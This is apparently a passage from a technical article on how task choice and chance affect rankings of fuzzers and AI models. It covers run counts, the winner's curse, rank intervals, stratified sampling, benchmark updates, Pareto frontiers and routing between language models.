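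The surveys show that authors' choices affected results, but rarely show why the authors made them. The choices tend to help the new fuzzer. Among the eight papers with unequal resources, at least five gave the new fuzzer an advantage and only one gave more resources to an existing fuzzer. Dishonesty could explain this pattern, but authors could also produce it by checking the set-up for mistakes only when their own fuzzer loses. Schloegel and colleagues say they don't mean to accuse anyone.

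There are signs that AFLFast's designers acted in good faith. Two of them, Böhme and Roychoudhury, helped Klees and colleagues with the fuzzer for the study that weakened the evidence for AFLFast's superiority. They later studied with Wolff how the choice of programs and starting files changes rankings.

On LMArena, companies clearly tested multiple versions on purpose, and the operator allowed it. But Singh and colleagues couldn't see the final scores of other companies' private versions, so their data show that Meta could pick the best of 27 versions but not how much it gained by doing so.

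The evidence of intent is more direct for one version of Llama 4 that Meta entered. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena described this version as customised to appeal to human voters and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta had therefore tuned it for the kind of judgment the leaderboard measures. LMArena didn't accuse Meta of deception in the statement, but said that Meta had interpreted the leaderboard's policy differently from what LMArena expected.

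## How can the effect of task choice be told apart from chance?

Chance can affect a ranking in three places:

- **Runs:** a system can score differently when it repeats the same task, because of random numbers, timing or hardware.
- **Items:** a task such as a mathematics test contains only some of the questions it could have contained.
- **Tasks:** a suite contains only some of the tasks that people use the systems for.

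Repeating the runs reduces only the uncertainty caused by random variation between runs. A lead can therefore be highly statistically significant and still hold only for the tasks in the suite.

Suppose an evaluator tests fuzzers A and B on four programs. With unlimited runs, A would lead in code coverage by 6, 4 and 1 percentage points on three of the programs and trail by 3 on the fourth, so its true average lead is 2 points. Single runs are noisy, and the difference between one run of A and one run of B has a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error of the average lead, which is its typical distance from the true value, is

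√((s² + v²/r)/T).

Here T is the number of programs, r is the number of runs of each fuzzer on each program, and v is the noise between runs, 8 points. The standard deviation of A's true lead across programs is s, 3.9 points. More runs reduce v²/r but don't change s².

| Runs per program | Standard error from runs | Standard error from the choice of programs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
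| 25 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

After 100 runs, A's lead is five times the standard error from runs. If the fuzzers were equally good on these programs, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a million tries. But if the four programs are a random sample from a larger group, the combined standard error is as large as the lead, and B could still be better for the group as a whole. A fifth program on which B led by more than 8 points would put B ahead.

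### How many runs does a fuzzer comparison need?

In *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, Zhang and colleagues measured how much noise comes from the machine, the fuzzer and the target program. To isolate the machine's noise, they modified AFL++ so that it never ran the target, and counted the inputs it got through in 23 hours. The standard deviation was 1.8% of the mean on their own server and 3.6% on Google's cloud.

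On 20 real programs, the standard deviation ranged from about 3% to 130% of the mean. In the most extreme case, the database SQLite, the fastest run tested nearly 21 times as many inputs as the slowest. Zhang and colleagues then fixed AFL++'s random numbers and the order in which it took inputs, but the spread was not significantly smaller.

Runs of AFL++ on the program bloaty diverged, even though AFL++ had rated bloaty as perfectly stable. One cause was a request to the operating system that occasionally failed, which slightly changed the program's route through its code. AFL++ therefore kept an input in some runs and discarded it in others.

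Code coverage varied much less, usually by under 10%, but still enough to change rankings. Zhang and colleagues found nine FuzzBench experiments from spring 2021 that tested the same versions of 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs, normally with 20 runs each. The ranking by median coverage changed between experiments on 21 of the 22 programs. In one case, a fuzzer fell from second to ninth when FuzzBench repeated the experiment.

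Some of these changes hardly matter. On the download tool curl, Honggfuzz beat AFL++ on May 25 and lost to it on May 29, but over all nine experiments Honggfuzz's coverage averaged 17,965 and AFL++'s averaged 17,960.

To estimate how many runs a comparison needs, Zhang and colleagues used a power analysis. Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. For a power of 95% and a significance level of 0.05, the number of runs of each fuzzer is approximately

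n ≈ 1.80 / (Φ(P/(√2 · CV)) − ½)².

P is the difference between the two fuzzers' means as a percentage of the baseline's mean. CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If the CV is 10%, detecting a 10% improvement takes about 27 runs, and detecting a 5% one takes about 94.

Twenty runs can reliably detect a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the noise. For the number of inputs tested, the smallest improvement they can reliably detect is 3.5% on OpenSSL but 53% on the color management library lcms.

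Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to code coverage, for every pair of the 11 fuzzers on 20 programs. In 54.63% of cases, 20 runs were enough to detect a difference if there was one. About 30% needed more than 20 runs, but no more than the 106 to 154 per fuzzer and program that the nine experiments produced together. The remaining 15% or so needed more than that.

Fuzzers that share most of their code are the hardest to tell apart. On every program, at least one pair derived from AFL needed more than 20 runs to tell apart. On the font renderer FreeType, separating AFL from FairFuzz would take an estimated 4,559 runs of each, or about 24 years of processor time. A difference that takes so many runs to detect is probably too small to matter to a user, so calling the pair a tie may be more sensible.

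### Why the top score is usually too high

With AI benchmarks, an evaluator can spend extra computing time on more attempts at the same items or on new items. New items usually help more. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has 60 items and gives each model three attempts at each. Its formula for the variance of a model's success rate p, written for n items and k attempts, is

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

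The correlation ρ is 0 if two attempts at the same item are unrelated and 1 if they always have the same result. If ρ is 0.5, even unlimited attempts at 60 items give no more precision than a single attempt at each of 120 items.

For a model that succeeds half the time on *sudo L7*, the margin of error is between 7.3 and 12.7 points, depending on ρ. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 52.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46.1%. Their 6.1-point gap is within the margin of error for a difference between two models, which is at least 10.3 points. Comparing the two models item by item could be more precise.

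Ranking adds another error, called the winner's curse, because the model in first place is more likely than the others to have been lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulate two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 items. The weaker model comes first about 43% of the time. The winning score averages 51.5%, about 1.2 points above the winner's average true rate of 50.3%. If the better model's true rate is ten points higher, it nearly always wins, and its score is hardly inflated.

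To estimate the inflation on a real leaderboard, Xu and colleagues draw items at random from the benchmark, with replacement, and rank the models on those items. They then subtract the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the draw, and average the difference over 5,000 draws. Each draw contains fewer items than the benchmark (268 instead of 500, for example), which makes its scores noisier, so they scale the average down to match the full size.

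Across 14 benchmarks, the method's corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench. The next table shows five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items | Models | Top score | Corrected top score | Models in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |
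| LiveBench, three categories combined | 318 | 81 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 1 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |

The last column comes from the same random draws. A model's rank interval is the range of positions it holds in the middle 80% of the draws. Models belong to the same tier if their intervals all share at least one position. The 13 leading models on SWE-bench Verified are in the same tier because all their intervals include sixth place. The two models tied for first place came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed model in 26.4%.

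The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. In those seven cases, the scores alone are weak evidence that the new leader was better than the old one, though it may have been.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction by ranking the models on half the items and checking the winner's score on the other half. Averaged across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

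The size of the leading tier is less certain. If the intervals cover 99% of the draws instead of 80%, the tier on SWE-bench Verified grows from 13 models to 29. If the method treats all items from one code repository as rising and falling together, the tier shrinks to four models, but the correction to the top score barely changes.

### More items or more tasks?

A suite with many items can look more informative than it is. The 19 image tasks in VTAB have between 711 and 73,728 items each, according to *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). For a model that is right half the time, the standard error from sampling items is 1.9 percentage points on the smallest task and 0.2 on the largest. Adding items to the smallest task would make its score more precise, but the suite would still have only 19 tasks.

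Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show the difference with real data. They compared 15 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt, for a total of 570,000 answers per model.

Treating every answer as a separate piece of evidence made the differences between models so clearly significant that each model had only one plausible rank. Averaging each model's answers within a subject and treating the 57 subjects as the evidence instead made the rank intervals overlap, and three models could plausibly be fourth. The models' average scores were the same in both analyses.

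Neuhof and Benjamini also used the 100 prompt wordings as the evidence, and the models were again clearly separated. They stayed clearly separated with only 57 wordings, so the overlap between models doesn't come simply from having fewer units. The models' relative performance varied more from subject to subject than from wording to wording.

The 570,000 answers show which model did best on these questions, but the analysis by subject is the relevant one for someone who wants to use a model on a subject that isn't in MMLU.

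### Rank intervals for a new task

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, estimate the range of ranks that a system could have on a new task. The method has four steps:

1. On each task, compare every pair of systems with a statistical test, using their scores on the same items. Make the test stricter to allow for the many comparisons.
2. Turn the results into a range of ranks. If a systems are significantly better than the one in question and b are significantly worse, out of M in total, its rank is between a + 1 and M − b. With ten systems, two better and five worse, the range is third to fifth.
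3. For each system, collect its ranges from all N tasks. Sort the best ranks in these ranges from lowest to highest number, and do the same with the worst ranks.
4. Choose an error rate α and cut off the extremes. The interval starts at position (N + 1)α/2 in the sorted list of best ranks, rounded down, and ends at position (N + 1)(1 − α/2) in the list of worst ranks, rounded up.

The last step works because, if the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones, its range is equally likely to fall at any position in the sorted order, so the chance that it extends beyond the interval is at most α/2 at each end. The true rank on the new task can also lie outside the range from step 2, so the total error rate is at most α plus the error rate of step 2.

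Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to TabArena, which compares 44 models on 51 spreadsheet-style datasets. They set α to 0.5, so the interval runs from the 13th best rank to the 39th worst rank. They also allowed a 5% error in step 2, so the interval is guaranteed to contain the true rank on a new dataset at least 45% of the time. The actual figure is usually higher, and was at least 73% in simulations of uncorrelated models without ties at the same α.

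Two of the top models, RealMLP and CAT, had identical final intervals for different reasons. CAT's ranges were wide on most datasets, so it often couldn't be distinguished from its rivals. RealMLP's ranges were narrow on some datasets and wide on others, and its performance varied greatly. Its ranges were narrower on datasets that involve predicting a number, so its rank is more predictable there. The individual ranges are therefore worth publishing alongside the final interval.

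This method can't give strong guarantees for small suites. With N tasks, α must be at least 2/(N + 1), or the interval includes every possible rank. The guarantee therefore can't exceed 80% for a suite of nine tasks, like the Intelligence Index, or 60% for a suite of four, even before accounting for the error from step 2.

More tasks allow a stronger guarantee but don't necessarily make the interval narrower. In the example with fuzzers A and B, testing more programs would give a more precise estimate of A's average lead. But if leads in the larger group vary as much as they do in the suite, A's lead on the next program would still vary by about four points.

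### Resampling the tasks

A simpler method is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the tasks. An evaluator draws as many tasks as the suite contains, with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then recalculates the overall scores and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms a 95% confidence interval.

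*AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents tune the settings of machine-learning programs, used 20,000 such draws. In each draw, it kept the original number of tasks per research category and scored every system on the same tasks. The choice of tasks added noticeable uncertainty, especially for systems whose gains came from a few tasks or categories. Some agents ran only once, so their intervals don't include variation between runs.

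For A and B, we can count all 256 possible draws of four programs. If we have enough runs to know the true leads, A is ahead in 221 draws, B is ahead in 31, and four are ties. The middle 95% of A's average leads runs from −1.25 to 5 points. This range is probably too narrow, because four programs are too few to estimate well how much the leads vary. A standard t-interval, which allows for the small sample, runs from −4.2 to 8.2 points.

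The bootstrap can also show no uncertainty when some exists. If A led on all four programs, it would lead in every draw, even though B might lead on a fifth. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) describes a similar case, in which resampling a sample of all zeros always gives an average of zero.

The bootstrap's rank intervals are also less reliable when systems are closely tied. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini that resampled the data within a task, the intervals contained the true rank only 66% of the time when some systems were tied, compared with 98% for the pairwise tests in steps 1 and 2. Xu and colleagues draw smaller samples because the ordinary bootstrap has this problem.

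Even so, resampling is an easy way to find a lead that depends on one task. For example, QSYM's lead in rare bugs across 20 programs came from tcpdump. About 36% of random draws of 20 programs, with replacement, would leave out tcpdump, and MOPT would lead in many of those.

### Are the tasks a random sample?

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses when test results carry over to new data. One condition is that the test data are a random sample from an underlying population. Tasks rarely meet this condition, because nobody has a list of all the programs people might fuzz or all the jobs they might give a language model. Instead, benchmark organisers usually choose tasks that are available, well known or easy to score.

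Resampling can't make up for a missing kind of task. If a suite has no video software, neither does any of the 20,000 draws, so even a narrow interval gives no information about results on video software. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which estimates how far agents' results carry over to new items and benchmarks, states that its estimates apply to benchmarks that resemble those already on the leaderboard and don't show that a benchmark represents all real-world uses.

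Tasks may also be less independent than the methods assume. The same fuzzer is likely to do best on two programs that use the same image library, so they provide less evidence than two unrelated programs would. Tuning a system to the suite also violates the assumption of independence.

Efforts to reduce noise can make a sample of tasks less representative. Zhang and colleagues suggest short pilot experiments to find programs that separate fuzzers well, since thousands of runs are impractical. Neuhof and Benjamini show how to leave out MMLU subjects on which the models hardly differ, which removes 27 of the 57. Both make it easier to see which system is better when there is a difference, but they also make the choice of system seem to matter more often than it does.

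If the intervals leave A's lead uncertain even when we treat the four programs as a random sample, the data can't establish that A is better for software in general. A narrow interval would support that claim only if we had separate reasons to think the programs were representative.

A random hold-out test doesn't check this assumption either. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini set aside ten randomly chosen MMLU subjects and calculated intervals from the other 47. For every model, the intervals covered the new results at least as often as guaranteed. But the ten subjects came from the same collection as the rest, so the test doesn't show how well the intervals would cover results on tasks from elsewhere.

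Leaving out a whole group of tasks is a harder test. Each of VTAB's three groups has a different winner, so the leader of any one group would fail this test.

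## What can evaluation designers do to make rankings fairer?

The easiest remedy is for designers to state what the ranking is for. Finding the "best fuzzer" is too vague a goal to determine which programs belong in the suite. A more specific goal, such as finding the "best fuzzer for finding crashes in image and video libraries within a day, starting from valid files", settles the kinds of program, the time limit and the seed corpus, and lets readers check whether the suite matches it. The narrower claim will probably attract less attention.

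### Before the runs

The designer then lists the kinds of task that the intended use involves, gives each kind a weight, and samples tasks within each kind. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. If kind k has weight W_k and a system averages m_k on the sampled tasks of that kind, the system's overall score is Σ W_k m_k. Adding ten coding tasks makes the coding score more precise without changing coding's weight in the overall score.

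Suppose people will use a system half for coding and half for office work. System A leads B by an average of 10 points on coding tasks and trails by 6 on office tasks, so it is 2 points better overall. Within each kind, A's lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the designer draws ten tasks at random from both kinds together, the standard error of A's average lead is √((16 + 64)/10) = 2.8 points, where 16 is the variance within the kinds and 64 the variance between them. B comes out ahead in about 24% of such samples, mostly because they contain too many office tasks. If the designer instead draws five tasks of each kind, to match the use, the standard error falls to √(16/10) = 1.3 points and B comes out ahead in about 6% of samples. Drawing from both kinds together would take 50 tasks to reach the same precision.

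Random sampling within a kind needs a list to draw from. *Green Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Ounjai, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2023) suggests drawing target programs from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which then covered about 850 open-source projects. Developers of a new fuzzer would then no longer choose the programs it is tested on. But someone has to make every program work with every fuzzer, and the projects in OSS-Fuzz aren't a random sample of all software.

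Without a list, a designer can at least measure how varied the suite is. In *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks*, Paaßen and Davi (2026) chose 20 programs written in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, and counted the outside libraries each one depends on. Of the 1,070 libraries, 629 were used by only one program and 40 by more than half. The programs clearly differ from one another, but that doesn't make them typical of what people fuzz. No fuzzer was best on all 20. The Rust version of AFL++ beat the Rust version of Honggfuzz on six programs and lost on five.

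Designers should also draw each kind of task from more than one source. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) compared 14 language models on seven kinds of question, such as mathematics and coding, but took each kind from a single dataset. A model that did well in mathematics may therefore just have suited the mathematics dataset.

The designer should fix the weights and the scoring rule before seeing any results. Lee did this, then checked how other choices would have changed the ranking. Five different models came first across seven ways of scoring the same answers and separate results for three languages, so anyone who chose among these options after seeing the results could have picked the winner.

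Committing to rules early makes mistakes harder to correct. Lee had to raise the limits on answer length a day after committing to the rules, because of a configuration error, but did so before the main runs. A designer who publishes a dated plan can still make such corrections if they record each one.

A designer may also prefer one scoring rule to another because it is harder to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates the smallest number of datasets that someone would have to manipulate to put a given model first. That number depends on the scoring rule, so a designer could run the calculation on an older score table before choosing a rule.

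### Varying the conditions

FuzzBench starts every run on a program from the same seed corpus, so its ranking reflects only one starting point per program, and developers can tune their fuzzers to it. GreenBench, a version of FuzzBench modified by Ounjai and colleagues, starts each run from one file drawn at random from a large collection. Runs last 15 minutes instead of 23 hours, and each fuzzer gets 100 runs per program instead of 20.

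GreenBench can also end a run early. It draws five more files from the collection and lists the code that they reach but the starting file doesn't. The run stops once the fuzzer has covered everything on the list.

The next table shows the average ranks of six fuzzers on 20 programs (lower is better).

| Fuzzer | Fixed seeds, 24-hour runs | Random seeds, 24-hour runs | GreenBench |
|---|---|---|---|
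| AFL++ | 2.25 | 2.45 | 2.89 |
| Entropic | 3.10 | 2.33 | 3.41 |
| Eclipser | 3.20 | 3.80 | 3.75 |
| Honggfuzz | 3.43 | 3.20 | 3.14 |
| AFL | 4.20 | 4.30 | 3.68 |
| LibFuzzer | 4.83 | 4.93 | 3.96 |

Randomising the seeds moved first place from AFL++ to Entropic in the 24-hour runs. Ounjai and colleagues think AFL++ may have been overfitted to FuzzBench's fixed seeds. Another possible explanation is that the random seeds came from a long run of AFL++ itself. In the experiment on lcms, seeds generated by AFL hurt AFL and AFL++ most and put Entropic first. Designers who randomise seeds would do better to draw them from a collection built by several fuzzers.

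GreenBench uses about one-twentieth as much computation as FuzzBench. Its average ranks correlated at 0.83 with those from 24-hour runs with random seeds. It needs many short runs, because 20 per program gave a correlation of only 0.60.

However, 0.83 was the best of three attempts, and the other two gave 0.77 and 0.74. AFL++ ranked first in all three, while Entropic ranked first in the 24-hour runs with random seeds. This may be because a 15-minute run favors fuzzers that find new code quickly. Ounjai and colleagues suggest using GreenBench while developing a fuzzer and FuzzBench for the final paper, which seems right if long runs matter.

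The settings of AI models matter in a similar way. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on the OSWorld benchmark at both low and medium reasoning effort. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, it scored 35.3% at low effort and 59.9% at medium. A leaderboard that tested every model at low effort would have been fair to Gemini on OSWorld but very misleading on OSWorld 2.0.

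### What to publish afterwards

The full score table is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate everything else from it. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, asks for one plain file with a row for each agent on each task, giving the result, the model, the software around it and the date. The organiser already has this information, so publishing it takes almost no extra work.

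The file should also record where each task came from. Xu and colleagues needed to know the tasks' code repositories to find that the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified depends heavily on whether related tasks are grouped. On four other variants of SWE-bench, the same grouping removed at most two models from the leading tier.

The designer can use the score table to recalculate the ranking with each task left out, then with each kind of task left out. In *DashArena* (2026), which compares eight models on building interactive dashboards, leaving out any one topic reversed the order of at most two of the 28 pairs of models, and no model moved more than two places. Giving every topic equal weight swapped only DeepSeek and Gemini, whose margins of error overlapped.

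*DashArena* also includes rankings from smaller samples of its 120 tasks. The average Kendall's tau with the full ranking was 0.81 for 25 tasks and 0.945 for 100, and the same model came first in all 300 samples of 100. The results for 100 tasks are slightly weaker evidence of a stable ranking than they seem, because any two of those samples share at least 80 tasks. A single model judged the dashboards throughout, so none of these checks would reveal a bias in the judge.

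The designer can report the share of reasonable task weightings under which each system wins. In the earlier four-task example, suppose any weight from 10% to 40% is reasonable for each task. In steps of 10 percentage points, that gives 44 possible weightings.

| Weight of task 1 | Weightings | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 20% | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 30% | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
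| 40% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Any | 44 | 22 | 14 | 8 |

A wins with half of the weightings, but this doesn't mean it has a 50% chance of being the best system for a particular reader, because A is always the best choice for readers who care a lot about task 1 and never for those who hardly care about it. The rows are therefore more useful than the total, which also depends on the range of weightings the designer considers reasonable.

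*BankerToolBench* (2026) reports this kind of check for AI agents that do investment-banking work. Graders score each piece of work against criteria worth 1, 3, 5 or 10 points. The designers tried three other scales, including 1, 9, 25 and 100, and also tripled the weight of each category of criteria in turn. GPT-5.4 came first every time, so its lead doesn't depend much on the weights. It could still depend on luck, because every version reuses the same runs.

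*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) measures how far language models change the style of their answers when the prompt changes. The same four models led under every combined score, but the order of the top three depended on the weights, and the paper calls that order an artefact. Readers can use a statement of which rankings depend on the weights more easily than a list of correlations.

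Alongside the ranking, evaluation designers should report rank intervals that allow for variation between tasks, as Neuhof and Benjamini recommend. They should also analyze how rank varies with the properties of the tasks, using something like the regression that Wolff and colleagues used for program size and seeds. This analysis needs a varied set of tasks and usually more runs.

### Smaller suites

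Testing on more kinds of task, with more seeds and more settings, costs more money. Ndzomga puts the typical cost of testing one AI agent on a group of well-known agent benchmarks at about $800, and a single run of an expensive agent on one of those benchmarks cost $2,829. Researchers have therefore looked for small sets of tasks that give the same ranking as the full suite.

Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. The idea comes from the theory of educational testing. If an agent has probability p of solving a task, the information that the result gives about its ability is proportional to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.21 when p is 30% or 70%, but only about 0.05 when p is 5%, so a task that nearly every agent fails does little to separate them.

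Across eight benchmarks, the average rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.910 for tasks of medium difficulty, 0.816 for the same number of random tasks and 0.638 for the hardest ones. On the benchmarks and tests that all the methods had in common, the correlation for medium-difficulty tasks averaged 0.94 and was never below 0.87. Keeping only these tasks removed 44% to 70% of the total. On the six benchmarks with cost data, this would save about $450 of the roughly $720 it costs to evaluate a typical agent.

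The method needs results from five to ten agents on the full suite before it can start, and it fails when few tasks are of middling difficulty. SciCode, for example, had only four such tasks out of 65. Because the selected tasks were of middling difficulty for past agents, two new agents that solve nearly all of them will be hard to tell apart without the harder tasks that were removed. Ndzomga therefore recommends returning to the full suite after a large jump in capability.

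In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) choose whole datasets instead of single tasks, before running any of the models they want to rank. They describe each dataset by measurable properties, such as its size or the shape of its data. One of their methods starts with the most unusual dataset and keeps adding the one least like those already chosen.

Five well-chosen datasets from a collection of 112 time-series datasets were enough to rank 35 methods with a correlation of 0.95 to the full ranking. Random choice did nearly as well, with an average correlation of about 0.92 over suites of two to 20 datasets, compared with 0.95 for the best selection method. For recommender systems, both averages were about 0.82, so careful selection didn't help.

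The next table gives the number of datasets needed for a correlation of at least 0.90, as the median over the successful selection methods.

| Field | Datasets in the full suite | Needed on average | Needed to be fairly sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements over time | 112 | 5 | 11 |
| Language | 57 | 5.5 | 12 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 15 | More than 20 |

Aggarwal and colleagues also found that some benchmarks can be cut much further than others. They looked for the smallest set of tasks that reliably kept a rank correlation of 0.95. OSWorld shrank from 295 tasks to 50, but OSWorld 2.0 only from 63 to 52.

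All these methods use the full suite's ranking as the correct answer, so a subset that reproduces that ranking also reproduces its bias. If the full suite has no video software, or gives near-duplicates too much weight, a subset whose ranking has a 0.95 correlation with the full suite's has almost the same fault and only takes fewer resources to run. GreenBench has this limitation too, because it uses the same 20 programs as FuzzBench.

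Ndzomga acknowledges that benchmark tasks are a convenience sample and that adding more of them doesn't remove the bias. He argues that rankings suffer less than scores, because a bias that shifts or stretches all scores alike leaves the order unchanged. That is true, but a skewed task mix favors systems that happen to be good at the overrepresented tasks. The best use for the savings may therefore be to add the kinds of task that the full suite lacks.

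### Keeping a suite up to date

Even a well-chosen suite becomes less useful as developers tune their systems to it and its software goes out of date. An organiser can keep the tasks secret or replace them regularly. Secret tasks are harder to tune for, but outsiders have to trust the organiser that the tasks are sensible. Replacing tasks regularly lets outsiders inspect them, but it takes constant work.

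Magma shows how much work it takes to keep a benchmark up to date. Its designers take real bugs that developers have fixed and put them back into current versions of the programs, with a small check that records when a fuzzer triggers each one. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) report in *The Impact of Magma* that the 2021 version had nine programs and 138 bugs. By 2025, the programs had changed so much that 57 of the bugs no longer fitted the code. The team repaired most of them, dropped 11 and released a version with 127 bugs in the same nine programs.

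They also found 246 newly reported vulnerabilities in the nine programs. The total number of bugs fell by 11, the number they dropped, which suggests that the update mainly preserved old bugs and added few or no new ones. In a test of the new version, AFL++ triggered 40 bugs, Honggfuzz 28 and LibFuzzer 10.

Paaßen and Davi evaluate fuzzers without reinserting bugs. They measure how quickly a fuzzer reaches code where a Rust programmer has switched off some of the language's safety checks, because memory errors can arise only there. Any current Rust program with such code can join the suite. The drawback is that a fuzzer can reach a risky line without finding a bug there.

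Every update to a benchmark makes it harder to compare results over time. AFL++'s 40 bugs out of 127 can't be compared with an older fuzzer's count out of 138, because both the bugs and the programs have changed. Paaßen and Davi recommend keeping some programs from earlier evaluations and replacing others. The organiser can then report results on the shared programs separately, and can run a few old systems on the new version to see how much the scores shift. Both steps require extra runs, and developers have had the longest time to tune their systems for the shared programs.

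### Publishing more than one ranking

Designers can also stop naming a single winner. The simplest alternative is to publish a separate ranking for each use, such as one for coding and one for office work. A website can let readers weight the tasks themselves and see the ranking change. This suits people who know what they need, but many readers don't know which weights to choose, and a developer can quote whichever weights put its own system first.

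Designers can also apply dominance to measures such as score, time and cost, and list only the systems that no other tested system beats on every measure the reader cares about. These systems form the Pareto frontier. Aggarwal and colleagues publish frontiers instead of one overall ranking. On OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 at low effort scored 87.6% in 86 seconds per task, and GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 90.8% in 90 seconds. Astra at its highest setting and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 91.6% in about 127 seconds, but Astra cost $0.71 per task and Gemini cost $0.11.

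On OSWorld 2.0, every agent on the frontier for score and time was a version of Astra. Astra at its high setting scored 75.0% at $7.39 per task, while Gemini at medium effort scored 59.9% at $2.91. A frontier rules out many systems without requiring the designer to weight the measures. None of the freely downloadable models was on a frontier for either benchmark. But a frontier still leaves the reader with several candidates, and the list gets longer with each measure the designer adds.

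### Choosing a system for each task

If different systems win different tasks, a user could pick a system for each task. The computer scientist John Rice described this in 1976 as the algorithm selection problem. It starts from a set of problems, a set of algorithms, a performance measure p, and features f(x) that are measurable before solving a problem x. The goal is to find a rule S that uses the features to pick an algorithm, so that the performance p(S(f(x)), x) is as high as possible over the problems of interest.

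In the four-task example, A alone averages 70 points. Picking the best system for each task would give 90, 80, 74 and 70, an average of 78.5. Selecting a system for each task can therefore gain at most 8.5 points, and a poor selection rule could do worse than always using A.

*autofz* (Fu, Lee and Kim, 2023) selects among fuzzers during the run, in ten-minute rounds. At the start of each round, all the fuzzers share their useful inputs and take short turns on the target program. If one gets far enough ahead of the weakest in new code coverage, autofz gives it the rest of the round. Otherwise, after five minutes, autofz divides the remaining time among them in proportion to their progress.

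On the image tool exiv2, Angora pulled ahead within 30 seconds and was given the rest of the first round. RedQueen won the second round, so a ranking made after the first round would have put the wrong fuzzer at the top for the second. The third round had no clear leader.

Over 24 hours, autofz covered more code than any of its component fuzzers on 11 of 12 programs, losing only to RedQueen on pdftotext. Fu and colleagues compared it with a fixed team of four fuzzers that another method, CUPID, had selected using programs from Google's Fuzzer Test Suite. The two did about equally well on that suite. On programs from UNIFUZZ, autofz did 84% better, although it had six fuzzers to choose from. Fuzzers chosen for their results on one suite can therefore be a poor choice for another.

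Some of autofz's advantage comes from cooperation, because each fuzzer can build on inputs that the others found. To isolate the effect of selecting fuzzers, Fu and colleagues tested a version that shares inputs but gives every fuzzer equal time. This version usually covered less code than autofz, so selection does help. In one test with five fuzzers, it spent 40% of its time on the two weakest, while autofz spent 22%. The researchers left out programs whose coverage levels off early, where choosing well would probably matter less.

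### Routing between language models

A router is a program that decides which language model should answer each question. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods and found that different models led in mathematics, coding and logic, but several routers, including a commercial one, failed to reliably beat the best single model. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the benchmark's average scores for 20 small models.

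| How the model is chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8 |
| The best single model for everything | 68.0 |
| The best router | 71.9 |
| The best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.1 |
| A correct model for each question if there is one, chosen with hindsight | 91.6 |

The best router gained almost four of a possible 24 points. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *The Routing Plateau*, with 21 routers on five benchmarks. The top five were within 0.22 points of one another on average, and the best router scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect choice of model for each question. A very simple method, which looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them, did about as well as any. With ten times as much training data and other improvements, eight routers gained an average of only 1.24 points.

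Picking the right model for every question is an unrealistic target, partly because some models get the right answer by luck, though luck explains little of the gap between routers and that target. When Lu and colleagues judged each model by the majority of ten answers instead of one, the score from perfect picks on their own benchmark fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. They think routers mostly learn which models are strong in general and can't tell which one will get a particular question right.

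Lee's results are more encouraging. A model got credit for a question only if it was right in two identical runs. The best single model got 245 of the 294 questions right. For 29 of the questions it missed, at least one other model was right. Using one fixed model for each of the seven kinds of question recovered 21 of those 29. Lee's final table, which assigns a model to each kind of question in each language, got 262 right for $3.33, compared with $7.69 for the best single model.

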